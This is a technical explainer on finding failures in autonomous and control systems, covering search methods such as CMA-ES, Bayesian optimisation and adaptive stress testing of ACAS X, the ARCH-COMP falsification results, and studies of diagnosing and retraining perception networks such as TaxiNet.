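The best-known variant in falsification is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). Like the cross-entropy method, it draws from a bell curve and moves the centre towards the best draws, but it measures their spread from the old centre. The five draws kept in round 1 lie within a few metres of each other, but their spread around the old centre of 70 m is 26 m. CMA-ES blends this figure into its current spread, so the distribution grows in the direction where scores are falling. It also learns which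 settings to change together, such as a shorter distance and a wetter road. It needs a batch of runs for each step and can still settle in a local minimum.

### Predicting the score

When one simulation takes minutes or hours, a search has to choose each scenario carefully. *Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the scores so far. The model predicts the score of any untested scenario and gives an uncertainty for it. The program uses these predictions to pick the scenario that looks most worth testing, runs it, and refits the model.

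Suppose the model predicts a score of 10 ± 2 for one scenario and 20 ± 15 for another. One common rule subtracts twice the uncertainty from each prediction and runs the scenario with the lowest result. Here the results are 6 and −10, so the program runs the second scenario even though its predicted score is higher. As runs accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks near the tested scenarios, and the search concentrates on scenarios with low predicted scores.

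Bayesian optimisation works well with few runs and can handle a simulator that gives slightly different scores each time. But the Gaussian processes it uses scale badly with both the number of settings and the number of runs.

### Building a scenario step by step

The methods above choose a whole scenario, run it, and check its score. Other methods choose what happens next during the run, so they can reuse the start of a promising run and change only the rest.

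One such method, the *rapidly exploring random tree*, comes from robot motion planning, where it finds a path around obstacles. In falsification, it looks for a path from a safe starting state to a failure. Suppose the system under test is a cruise controller following another car, and the state consists of the gap and the two speeds. The search picks a random target state, such as a gap of 3 m with both cars at 15 m/s. It finds the stored state closest to the target, tries several accelerations for the car ahead from there, and stores the resulting state that comes nearest to the target. Repeating these steps grows a tree of reachable states that spreads into unexplored parts of the state space.

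The search must read the simulator's state and be able to return to it, either directly or by replaying the run from the start. That rules out some simulators, including any that behave differently on each replay. The search also needs a sensible measure of distance between states, which is hard to choose because it's hard to decide whether 2 m of gap should count for more than 2 m/s of speed. If the system can reach only a small part of the state space, most targets are unreachable and the tree keeps growing toward the same boundary.

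A *reinforcement-learning adversary* is a program that learns from repeated runs how to make the system fail. At each step it observes the situation, chooses a disturbance such as braking by the car ahead, and receives a reward that is higher when the system is closer to failing. It learns a policy, so it can react to what the tested car does and be reused from new starting positions. It also works when the simulator has randomness. Corso and colleagues warn that training can take many runs and is sometimes brittle. Developers also use such adversaries to generate traffic for training driving systems.

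### Adaptive stress testing

A search that only lowers the score tends to find failures caused by reckless behaviour. The ship study avoided these by requiring the second ship to follow the rules. *Adaptive stress testing* instead looks for the most probable failure. Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced the method in 2015, and *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes it in full, with results for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X.

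ACAS X tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. Lee and colleagues belonged to the validation team and received prototypes as compiled software, whose internal state they could not see. They defined a failure as a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

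The simulated pilots obey ACAS X perfectly, but only after five seconds for a first instruction and three seconds for later ones. Otherwise they turn, climb and change speed according to a statistical model learned from radar recordings of US airspace, which assigns a probability to every manoeuvre. The adversary chooses these manoeuvres, one step per simulated second for up to 50 steps. Its reward has three parts:

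- at every step, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen manoeuvre;
- at the end of a run with a near-collision, a fixed bonus;
- at the end of a run without one, a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a higher total means a more probable sequence of manoeuvres. Suppose one near-collision takes three manoeuvres with a probability of 0.1 each, another takes a single manoeuvre with a probability of 0.0001, and everything else is routine. The totals are −6.9 and −9.2, so the first scores higher. The bonus has to be large, or the adversary would score higher by letting both aircraft fly normally. The distance penalty guides the search until it finds a near-collision, and from then on only probability matters, so the method doesn't distinguish a bad failure from a slight one.

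An adversary normally needs access to the simulator's state, but the compiled software did not expose it. Lee and colleagues therefore had the adversary choose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so a list of seeds can stand in for the hidden state, and replaying the list returns the simulator to that state.

The adversary searches these lists with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method also used in game-playing programs. Each iteration starts at the beginning of the encounter and follows seeds that have led to high rewards, with a bonus for those rarely tried. From time to time it adds a new seed to the tree, completes the run with random seeds, and updates the average reward of every seed along the way. The search adds new seeds slowly. With the settings used for ACAS X, a point in the tree visited 100 times has at most about 25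 seeds. Without this limit, the search would try a new seed each time and could not identify the good ones.

Lee and colleagues drew 100 two-aircraft encounters from the radar-based model and ran 2,000 iterations on each. The search found a near-collision in 18. In another 100 encounters, with three aircraft and 1,000 iterations each, it found 25. They also compared tree search with random sampling on two-aircraft encounters, giving both the same computing time. Random sampling found no near-collisions at any time limit they tried. The 18% is not an accident rate, because the encounters started on courses likely to end in a near-collision and the adversary then steered them towards one.

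In several two-aircraft failures, the planes crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded. By then, the aircraft told to climb was below the other and climbed towards it. The most useful three-aircraft failure was a fault in coordination. The systems coordinate in pairs, with one aircraft assigned to climb and the other to descend. In rare cases, all three aircraft received contradictory messages and were told to follow the same climb rate. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

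"Most probable" depends on the starting positions and the pilot model. The altitude-crossing example had a probability density of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ and the coordination fault about 6 × 10⁻⁷. These densities roughly rank the failures by likelihood, though they aren't probabilities. Some failures were even less likely than the model implied, because the simulator didn't account for the alerts about nearby traffic that ACAS X gives pilots before an instruction. These alerts make a sudden turn towards another aircraft less likely.

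A second version of the method compares two systems by running them side by side on the same seeds and rewarding failures that occur in only one. In 2,700 encounters, Lee and colleagues found 28 near-collisions with ACAS X that TCAS avoided, from 10 starting positions. In the reverse search, they found 39 with TCAS that ACAS X avoided, from 22 starting positions. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because it is designed to warn later than TCAS, which cuts unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. The main evidence that ACAS X is safer overall came from ordinary simulations of up to 75 million encounters, in which it reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17 to 54%. The aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

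Researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to flight management systems, self-driving cars and large language models, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025).

### Testing an imitation of the system

If running the system is expensive, a search can practise on a cheap imitation, or *surrogate model*. Bayesian optimisation imitates only the score. A surrogate of the system predicts the whole trajectory, and the search works in a loop:

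1. Run the real system a few times and train the surrogate on the recordings.
2. Search the surrogate for an input that breaks the safety property.
3. Run the real system on that input.
4. If the real system fails too, report a counterexample. If not, add the run to the training data and start again.

The third step is essential because the surrogate may predict a failure where the real system has none. These false alarms are still useful, since they show where the surrogate is wrong in the region that matters for the search.

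Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, train a neural network to predict how fast each quantity is changing, then convert the network into an ordinary formula that serves as a surrogate for the system. Their program can search for a violation by following the formula's slope downhill, which it couldn't do with a black box.

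They tested this on a controller that holds a magnet at a commanded height above an electromagnet. One rule requires the magnet to settle near its new height within two seconds of drifting away from it. The method broke this rule in all ten trials by changing the commanded height faster than the magnet could follow. It needed 3.0 runs of the real system on average, compared with 38.6 for random sampling. It broke a second rule after an average of 2.4 runs. It broke a third rule in only six of ten trials, each limited to ten runs. Random sampling broke that rule in eight of ten trials, but took 457 runs on average.

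These counts leave out the time spent training the surrogate, so the saving matters only when the real system is slow to run. Kötz and colleagues also chose the magnet because its behaviour is smooth. Their method cannot yet handle systems, such as gearboxes, that switch between modes.

### The ARCH-COMP results

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that test and verify control systems. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) report the latest falsification results in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*. Eight tools took part, each with ten trials per rule and up to 1,500 simulations per trial. The test problems include an automatic transmission, an engine's fuel control, the levitating magnet, a line of five cars, an F-16's ground-collision avoidance, a steam condenser and a pacemaker. All are small models compared with the software of a self-driving car, and none involves camera images.

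The table shows in how many of the ten trials the system broke a rule, with the average number of simulations those trials took in brackets. ARIsTEO searches a simple surrogate. CRLFal trains a reinforcement-learning adversary, with a limit of 100 simulations instead of 1,500. ForeSee combines CMA-ES with a tree search that decides which part of the rule to attack. GLLMPro uses a language model, GPT-5, to suggest inputs. Ψ-TaLiRo uses Bayesian optimisation and splits its 1,500 simulations among all the rules for one system.

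| Rule | Random | ARIsTEO | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
| Transmission: third gear, once engaged, holds for 2.5 s | 10 (1.5) | 10 (1.7) | 10 (13) | 10 (1.3) | 10 (1.7) | 10 (4.1) |
| Transmission: if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 s | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) | 6 (782) |
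| Five cars: a nested rule about the gaps between them | 10 (37) | 10 (33) | 10 (4.5) | 10 (52) | 7 (251) | 10 (32) |

Khandait and colleagues declare no winner, and the table shows that the results depended on the rule. Random sampling never found a violation of the first rule, while GLLMPro found one on its first attempt every time. Almost any input breaks the second rule, so a clever search gains nothing over random sampling. On the third rule, random sampling was more reliable than ARIsTEO, GLLMPro and Ψ-TaLiRo.

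GLLMPro succeeded on the first rule because its prompts include the names of the inputs, from which a language model can infer that full throttle and no braking will make a car go fast. Random sampling is very unlikely to hold the throttle near its maximum throughout. The rule about the five cars is an artificial one designed to be complicated, and the names presumably helped less there.

CRLFal looks strongest overall in the table, but its developers reported no results for some of the other systems, including the magnet and the pacemaker. Other entries depended on expert knowledge. For example, ATheNA's developers studied each model and wrote a separate scoring function for every rule. A tester with a new system can't assume that a tool will do as well without similar work.

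The way inputs are described can matter more than the search method. The steam condenser's pressure must stay within a narrow band during the last five seconds of a run. In 2026, no tool that reported a result for this requirement found a violation. In 2021, Breach found one in 48 of 50 trials, according to Ernst and colleagues. Breach used regular pulses as the input and searched only over their period and delay, so it had two numbers to choose instead of the 20 in the competition's standard format.

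### When random sampling is enough

Whether random sampling is enough depends mainly on how much of the scenario space fails and how many runs the tester can do. If a fraction p of the space fails, n random runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With ARCH-COMP's 1,500 runs, random sampling has a 95% chance of finding any failure that fills at least 0.2% of the space. With 100 runs, a failure must fill at least 3% of the space for random sampling to have the same chance of finding it.

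The tester doesn't know p in advance, but a few runs give a good indication of it. Ernst and colleagues note that when Breach consistently finds a violation within its first 100 simulations, before any score-guided search begins, the problem is probably easy. The taxiing aircraft was an easy case, since it broke its rule in almost half of the random scenarios. Starting every search with some extreme and some evenly spread scenarios therefore takes little computation, and the guided methods can reuse the scores.

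Random samples can also run in parallel because no run depends on another, whereas Bayesian optimisation and simulated annealing, in their basic forms, need each result before choosing the next scenario. Random sampling also covers the whole space evenly. A guided search that has found one failure tends to find many more like it, so its table of failures is a poor guide to what else is wrong.

Guided search is worth using when failures are rare, as with ACAS X, or when each run is slow. If a simulator takes a millisecond to compute each step, a million 30-second runs at ten steps per simulated second take about three and a half days on one processor. If each run takes an hour, a million runs would take more than a century, so a surrogate that finds a failure in three runs saves a great deal of time.

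## Diagnosing failures and retraining a perception network

After a search finds failing scenarios, engineers have to work out why the system failed in them. They start with the error table, which has one row per run with the scenario's parameters and the robustness score. They can add columns for things the sampler did not choose directly, such as whether the road runs through a forest. Patterns in the table suggest causes, but engineers usually need further tests to confirm them.

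### Reading an error table

*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) introduced error tables in a study of squeezeDet, a neural network that finds cars in camera images. A program made the test images by pasting one to three cars onto a picture of a road. Fourteen settings determined each image, including the background, the cars' models and positions, the brightness and the contrast. Because the program placed the cars, the correct answer for each image was known without anyone having to label it.

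The simplest analysis counts which combinations of features occur most often among the failures. In 500 misread images, a forest road with one white car facing away and the other cars facing the camera appeared 13 times. Dreossi and colleagues concluded that the network does not detect white cars driving away on forest roads. The count alone can't establish this, because if the combination made up 2.6% of all generated images, it would appear about 13 times in any 500, whether or not it caused errors. Their table contained only failures, so the combination's frequency couldn't be compared with its frequency in correctly read images. VerifAI's later tables also include passing runs.

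The study used principal component analysis on the columns with numerical values. This treats each failing image as a point with one coordinate per column and finds the direction in which the points spread out most. That direction had weights of 0.74 for the sideways position of the first car, 0.45 for brightness and 0.44 for contrast. In one place the study takes a large weight to mean that the network fails whatever the feature's value, and in another that the network is sensitive to the feature. These interpretations are incompatible, and the first fits the calculation better, since a feature that varies widely among the failures is unlikely to be what they have in common.

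Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, compares a network's failures with its successes to find which image features affect its error. The method deliberately varies each feature, groups the images by that feature's value, and calculates F, the variation in error between the groups divided by the variation within them. F is close to 1 if the feature makes no difference. Sarkar tested the method on a network that recognises simple shapes, after planting two faults in its training images: each shape always appeared at its own horizontal positions, and only a few of the 40 possible orientations occurred. The method detected both faults, with a statistically significant F of 45.9 for orientation and 2.1 for horizontal position. But the size of the shape, which had no planted fault, had an F of 5.8, so an engineer who started with the highest F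 would have tried to fix size before horizontal position.

### Retraining an object detector

Dreossi and colleagues trained squeezeDet on 1,500 generated images and tested it on 750 others. Its precision (the share of its detections that were real cars) was 98.5%, and its recall (the share of real cars that it detected) was 98.4%. They then searched for counterexamples, which they defined as images with precision or recall below 75%. No image had more than three cars, so missing a single car made an image a counterexample.

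The researchers collected 1,500 counterexamples with each of four sampling methods, added half of each collection to the training set and kept the other half for testing. A fifth test set mixed all four kinds. On these five test sets, the original network's precision was between 37% and 74% and its recall between 49% and 84%.

These figures are low partly because the test sets contained only images the network had misread. In a separate experiment, random sampling found 103 counterexamples in 10,000 images. The low scores therefore describe roughly the worst 1% of the images the program could generate.

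The table shows how many percentage points retraining added to the average score on the five sets. For comparison, Dreossi and colleagues tried ordinary augmentation, which crops, mirrors and blurs existing training images.

| Images added to the training set | Gain in precision | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Altered copies of half the old images | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Counterexamples from random sampling | 14.4 | 14.6 |
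| Counterexamples from a Halton sequence | 16.1 | 14.6 |
| Counterexamples from cross-entropy sampling | 16.1 | 6.2 |
| Random counterexamples, kept a minimum distance apart | 15.0 | 14.3 |

Any retraining should improve results on such test sets somewhat, because the sets contain only the old network's mistakes and a retrained network makes somewhat different ones. If the old mistakes had been random, a retrained network that was still 98% accurate overall would have scored about 98% on them. After ordinary augmentation, precision on the mixed set was only 70%, so most of the failures must have had a lasting cause. Retraining on the counterexamples did more to correct that cause than ordinary augmentation did.

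It's less clear that the images helped because they were counterexamples. They also showed new scenes, with new combinations of cars and roads, whereas ordinary augmentation only altered existing ones. The study didn't compare them with 750 new images that the program generated without checking whether the network misread them. The TaxiNet team later made this comparison and got a different result.

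Dreossi and colleagues also repeated the loop, each time searching for counterexamples to the best network so far. Accuracy on the ordinary test set did not fall, and the third round's best network reached 99.7% precision and recall there. In that round, precision on the newest counterexamples rose from 53% to 88%, but it fell from 86% to 84% on the first round's counterexamples and from 82% to 81% on the second round's.

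The first search took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26. Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. They regard the growing search time as an informal measure of assurance, a claim that a later section examines. Later rounds take longer and may also improve the network less. *RePair* (2026) reports shrinking gains for a network that matches images to captions. One extra round of collecting the network's errors and training on them raised the share of images with the right caption ranked first from 62.64% to 63.02%, and another raised it to 63.11%.

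The error table made the search more efficient. In a new batch of counterexamples, the most common car models were a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat, and the most common backgrounds were a narrow forest bridge, an indoor car park and a city centre. Dreossi and colleagues suggested that the cars had unusual shapes and that the backgrounds had many details the network could mistake for cars. When they restricted the search to the features most common in the table, the search found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 for random sampling. Adding 250 of these images to the training set gave 76.6% precision on the mixed test set, close to the 77.0% from 750 random counterexamples. They did not test their explanations, but the table can guide a search even if the features in it did not cause the errors.

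### Finding the causes of TaxiNet's failures

The study of Boeing's taxiing aircraft went further and tested its explanations. In the first search, the aircraft broke its centreline rule in almost half of the random runs. The scenarios had only six parameters, so Fremont and colleagues plotted the score against each one instead of using the automatic analyses.

The plot for time of day showed that TaxiNet met the rule in almost every late-morning run but consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. The plot for position showed similar results along the whole runway, except that the aircraft veered completely off it in runs that started 1,350 to 1,500 m from its beginning. The airport map shows another runway crossing at about 1,450 m, and in the simulated images the centreline and edge markings are hard to see there.

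At 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did better under the clouds. Analyzing one feature at a time could miss this, because the two effects partly cancel when averaged over the day. Brightness could not explain the poor results on clear afternoons, since TaxiNet did very well at noon. The team compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the camera's view shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. The shadow is much fainter under clouds.

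The table wasn't enough to confirm that the shadow was to blame, because other things also change during an afternoon, such as the height of the sun. The team therefore fixed the aircraft's starting position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day. They ran this test once with shadows and once with shadows switched off, which is possible only in a simulator. The score fluctuated strongly through the afternoon with shadows on, but the fluctuations disappeared when they were off. This is much stronger evidence than a pattern in a table, because the two sets of runs differed only in the shadows.

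Tests can also rule out causes. The team originally added a tyre mark to the runway and varied its position and appearance, but dropped the mark after finding it had almost no effect.

The team still had to find out whether the neural network or the steering controller was causing the failures. They reran the counterexamples using the aircraft's true distance and angle from the centreline instead of the network's estimates, and the aircraft met the rule every time. All the failures therefore depended on errors by the network, so the team decided to retrain it. Retraining may not have been the only possible repair, since a different controller might have handled some of the same errors.

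### Retraining TaxiNet

The team first generated a completely new training set, the same size as the original, from the scenario description they had used for the search. They drew random starting conditions and took one image from each. They made a second, more evenly spread set with a Halton sequence. For a third, they took half the images from 1,200 to 1,600 m along the runway, around the intersection, and 35% from the first 400 m, where the retrained networks also did badly. Normally, 20% of the images would come from each of these stretches.

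| Training set | Runs that met the rule | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| New random images | 82% | 3.9% |
| New evenly spread images | 83% | 0.6% |
| New images, with more from the intersection and the start | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from training the network on the same range of conditions as the tests, not from counterexamples. The training set that raised the result from 55% to 82% contained ordinary images from the scenario description, none of them selected for causing failures. Training on this set removed the dependence on clouds and time of day, including the trouble with the shadow. Only the last step, to 86%, used the diagnosis. With about 4,000 runs, chance alone can move a result by about a percentage point, so the difference between 82% and 83% means little, but the drop in runway departures from 3.9% to 0.6% is too large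 to be chance.

The extra images from the intersection helped the network there, and the aircraft rarely left the runway, though it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. On the rest of the runway, the network did worse than those trained on ordinary images. Fremont and colleagues point out that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, although TaxiNet was only a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

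They also tried the approach that most resembles the counterexample-guided loop, which is to keep the existing network and train it further on its failures. They started from the 82% network, added 20% more images to its training set, and continued training for 20 passes through the data. They tried three kinds of extra images:

- More random images from the general scenario raised the result to 85%.
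- Images from a distribution of failures that VerifAI had learned by cross-entropy sampling left it at 82%.
- Images from the intersection alone, 1,350 to 1,550 m along the runway, lowered it to 73%.

The learned distribution was concentrated where the network was weak. After about 1,200 runs, it put 95% of its starting positions between 1,200 and 1,600 m and most of the rest at the very start of the runway. Even so, training on what the search found was worse than training on random images.

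### Why concentrating on failures can hurt

The overall result is an average over the whole runway, and only about 7.5% of runs start at the intersection, between 1,350 and 1,500 m. Fixing every failure there would raise the overall result by at most 7.5 percentage points, while a 10-point drop on the other runs would lower it by more than 9. The 82% network was already doing badly at the intersection, so most of its fall to 73% must have come from the rest of the runway. Neural networks often lose old abilities when they train on new data, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*.

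The share of training images taken near the intersection doesn't fully explain the fall. The stretch from 1,350 to 1,550 m supplies 10% of an ordinary training set, and adding 20% more images, all from that stretch, raises its share to 25% (0.3/1.2). The network trained on that set reached 73%. The best network reached 86%, but its training set took half its images from a 400 m stretch around the intersection, so the same 200 m supplied 25% of that set too.

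The two experiments differed in other ways. The 86% network trained on its mixture from the beginning, whereas the 73% network got the extra images after it had finished training. The experiments also used different validation sets, which are separate images that developers use to monitor training and often to choose which version of a network to keep. The 86% network had an ordinary validation set, while the 73% network's set included the same 20% of extra intersection images, which could have favoured a version that did well at the intersection and badly elsewhere. The study doesn't separate these explanations, and it reports only one network for each training set, so some of the difference could also be due to chance.

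The intersection images may also have been poor training data, though nobody has tested this explanation. If the centreline and edges are hard to see, the image contains little information about where the aircraft is. A network trained heavily on such images may learn to rely on other details, such as the markings of the crossing runway, that cause errors elsewhere.

A failing run also doesn't show which image the network misread. The team's method took one image from each starting position, but an aircraft that leaves the runway after 20 seconds may have done so because the network misread an image taken after 15. The network may read the starting image correctly, in which case adding that image to the training set does little to improve the network.

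### A later study of TaxiNet

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, returned to TaxiNet with a publicly available version of its training data. They looked for every starting position and angle from which the aircraft would leave the runway within 10 seconds. Because the aircraft's motion follows a simple formula, they could render one image at each of about a million positions and record how TaxiNet would steer there, instead of simulating a full run from each. They then trained a second neural network on these records to predict how close to the edge the aircraft would eventually get from any position. This took about 15 hours, whereas they estimated that a million simulated runs, at six seconds each, would have taken 70 days.

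Their diagnosis differs from the earlier one. The aircraft's shadow was visible in the evening images but made no significant difference. Clouds didn't matter much either, because the system shrinks and averages each image before passing it to the network. In the most interesting failure, TaxiNet mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered towards it. At night the marking was too dark to see, and the aircraft taxied safely from the same position. From other positions, darkness hid the centreline and caused failures.

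These results don't necessarily contradict the shadow test. The networks were trained differently, and the new rule only required the aircraft to stay on the runway, so one that drifted 3 m off the line because of a shadow would have passed. The results do show that a diagnosis applies to one version of a network and one safety property, so engineers can't assume it still holds after either changes.

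Chakraborty and colleagues also compared two ways of deciding which images count as failures. One labels an image by how wrong the network's estimate is, and the other by whether the aircraft goes on to leave the runway. The two often disagreed, because the aircraft recovered from large errors at some positions, while small errors at others built up until the aircraft left the runway. Changing the threshold for a "large" error did not resolve this. Studies that count every misread image as a counterexample, as the squeezeDet study does, may therefore devote much of their training to errors that wouldn't cause an accident and overlook some that would.

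The retraining set combined the original training data with images from the failing positions at one airport, in the morning and at night. The failure images were repeated often enough to influence the network, and the original data was kept to limit forgetting. After retraining, the set of failing starting positions shrank by 20%. At a second airport, the network's average error fell by 10%, but the aircraft now failed from some positions where it had succeeded with the old network. It also still failed where another runway merged from the right, because the added images contained nothing similar.

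Training on failures improved TaxiNet this time, possibly because the failures came from many positions along the runway and two lighting conditions instead of a single 200 m stretch. But Chakraborty and colleagues didn't try adding the same number of ordinary images, which worked best in the earlier study.

They also used the failures to train a separate network that recognises images that lead to failure, leaving TaxiNet unchanged. The aircraft slowed down whenever this network detected such an image, which reduced the set of failing positions by 42%. As noted earlier, faulty estimates don't always require a new network, and here the controller compensated for them.

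### Training at the edge of failure

Many failures are too extreme to be useful for training. If a car is already leaving the road, there may be no steering action that can save it, and so no correct action for the network to learn. In *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Biagiola and Tonella therefore looked for situations on the boundary between success and failure. They tested Dave-2, a network that steers a car along a lane using camera images, on a simulated track that it could already drive without mistakes.

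Their program picks a moment from a good lap and describes it by the car's position, direction and speed. It makes a slightly different copy and checks that the network can drive on from both. It then makes both situations harder in up to three steps, by moving the car away from the centre of the lane, turning it or speeding it up. If the network fails at the hardest step, the program tries a step in the middle and keeps halving the range until it finds a *boundary pair*, which is two situations at most 0.4 m, 3 km/h and 7.2 degrees apart with different outcomes. The network stays in its lane for 12.5 seconds from one and leaves it sooner from the other. Each search found about six pairs for the best version of the network.

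An autopilot that knew the exact shape of the track then took over in each pair's failing situation. If it kept the car in the lane, the program recorded the camera images and the autopilot's steering as new training data. Otherwise, the program discarded the case, so the new data came only from solvable scenarios.

Biagiola and Tonella retrained the network from scratch nine times, each time on the old data combined with new data from a different search. They tested the nine resulting networks on eight tracks that were not used in training. The table shows how often the car completed a lap.

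| Track | Before retraining | After retraining (average of nine networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror image of the training track | 0% | 0% |
| New track with 5 turns (curvature 0.34) | 56% | 72% |
| New track with 5 turns (curvature 0.32) | 0% | 0% |
| New track with 5 turns (curvature 0.28) | 70% | 93% |
| New track with 5 turns (curvature 0.31) | 1% | 16% |
| New track with 5 turns (curvature 0.28) | 23% | 78% |
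| New track with 7 turns | 0% | 1% |
| New track with 5 turns (curvature 0.33) | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 18.75% | 32.64% |

The study reports a success rate up to 16 times higher after retraining, a figure that comes from the track where the rate rose from 1% to 16%. The rise from 23% to 78% is more impressive. Retraining barely helped on the four tracks that the network could never complete before. One of these was a mirror image of the training track, which suggests that the network had learned the training track's particular bends. Retraining with the car placed at awkward angles on the same track couldn't correct that.

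A plausible explanation for the success on the other tracks is that the original training data came from an autopilot that always drove along the middle of the lane, so it contained hardly any examples of recovering from a mistake. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a similar gap in another driving system. The car steered around roadworks correctly from a moderate distance, but when the testers moved the car closer, it planned a path that hit the obstacle. The training data contained very little variety in lane changes because the expert driver that produced it always made them the same way.

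In both cases, training on any examples of recovery or sharper lane changes may be enough, even if they are not the ones at which the network fails. Biagiola and Tonella could have tested this by starting the autopilot from random off-centre positions for comparison, but they did not.

### Comparing failures with random images

Two more recent studies include the missing comparisons. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) tested a network that labels every pixel of a street photograph as car, road and so on. A search chose scenes in a driving simulator, and a second neural network turned them into realistic images. The search aimed to find images that the network misread and that differed from those already stored. The researchers added up to 900 of these images to the original 2,975 photographs, retrained the network and tested it on 500 other real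 photographs.

A follow-up by the same group, *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025), did the same for a network that identifies rocks and sand on Mars. It also tried a search that doesn't need correct labels. For example, the program compares the network's labels for an image with its labels for the mirror image, and if they differ, at least one set must be wrong. People still have to label the resulting images before the network can train on them.

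The scores in the table measure how well the network's labels overlap the correct ones, where 1 is perfect. For street photographs, the scores cover only cars. The last column gives the score that 5% of the Mars photographs fall below, which shows how bad the worst cases are. The last row uses the mirror-image search.

| Retraining | Streets, median | Mars, median | Mars, lowest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
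| None | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| More training on the old images | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Random generated images added | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Failures added, without the aim of variety | 0.86 | | |
| Varied failures added | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Varied failures added, found without right answers | | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Unlike in the TaxiNet result, varied failures did better than random images on both tasks. Variety seems to matter a great deal. On street photographs, failures that the search collected without regard to variety were barely better than random images (0.86 against 0.85). TaxiNet's intersection images had extremely little variety, since they all came from one stretch of runway.

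The Mars results also show why the comparison with plain extra training is necessary. Retraining with the failures raised the worst scores from 0.01 to 0.20, but extra training on the old images alone raised them to 0.17, so most of that gain cannot be credited to the failures. A quarter of the photographs originally scored above 0.77. That threshold fell to 0.63 after extra training on the old images and to between 0.67 and 0.69 after retraining with varied failures, so every form of retraining made the network worse on images it had handled well.

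In Sarkar's experiment with simple shapes, random images improved the network more than images aimed at its faults. Before the repair, the network recognised 49.9% of shapes in a balanced test set. Images generated from the diagnosis to target the two planted faults raised accuracy to 79.0%. The same number of random images raised it to 82.4%, and images that deliberately varied every feature raised it to 85.1%. The untargeted images had an advantage because they came from the same balanced mixture as the test set, whereas the targeted images were designed to correct the missing orientations but otherwise follow the faulty training data. As with TaxiNet, a developer who can generate images across the whole range of test conditions may gain more from doing so than from targeting the faults.

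Sarkar also tried to remove faults directly, by penalising the network whenever its internal representation changed with a feature that should not matter. In a task with simulated scenes, the penalty reduced F for the background from 89.8 to 9.8, but F for the camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. Sarkar calls this *sensitivity transfer*. The rise in F may overstate the problem, since F is a ratio and can rise when the other errors shrink, and the network's overall score improved from 0.948 to 0.998. But most of the remaining error depended on features the repair had not targeted, so an engineer who checked only the background afterwards would have missed it.

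## Adding failing scenarios to reinforcement learning

An engineer can correct a misread image by giving the network the right label, but a failing trajectory has no such label. If a ship passes too close to another, the recording contains every command the policy gave, but not which command was the mistake or what the ship should have done instead. Biagiola and Tonella solved this with an autopilot that had knowledge of the track and could demonstrate the correct steering. Without such an expert, the policy has to learn a better response by trial and error in the scenario.

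The adversaries described earlier use *reinforcement learning* to make a system fail, but it can also train the system itself. The policy might earn points for progress and lose them for a collision, and a learning algorithm makes actions followed by a high total reward more likely. When a counterexample is used for training, the simulator restarts the scenario many times with the same moves by the other vehicle, and the policy tries slightly different actions each time.

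### The training pool

Müller and colleagues used this method to train a policy that steers a ship. Their loop works as follows:

1. Sample a starting situation, with a goal for the tested ship and a second ship placed where an encounter is likely.
2. Search for manoeuvres by the second ship that make the current policy break the traffic rules. Stop at the first violation or after 320 simulated runs.
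3. Add the scenario to a pool of at most 1,024, dropping the oldest if the pool is full. Repeat the first three steps until there are 16 new scenarios.
4. Let the policy practise on scenarios drawn at random from the pool.
5. Update the policy from the rewards it received, and start again.

Training ends after 20 million practice steps. Each scenario lasts up to 20 minutes, divided into 80 steps of 15 seconds, and the search chooses the second ship's acceleration and turning at every step. The search therefore has to choose up to 160 numbers, and 320 runs are not many for that. The algorithm stores the result even when the search runs out of attempts, so the pool can also contain scenarios in which the policy obeyed the rules.

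Adding 16 new scenarios per round replaces the whole pool every 64 rounds. A scenario that the policy failed 60 rounds ago may be easy for it now. Keeping such scenarios takes some training time but makes the policy less likely to forget what it learned from them.

### The max-min objective

Researchers usually write the goal of this kind of training as

max over π of (min over f in F of J(π, f)).

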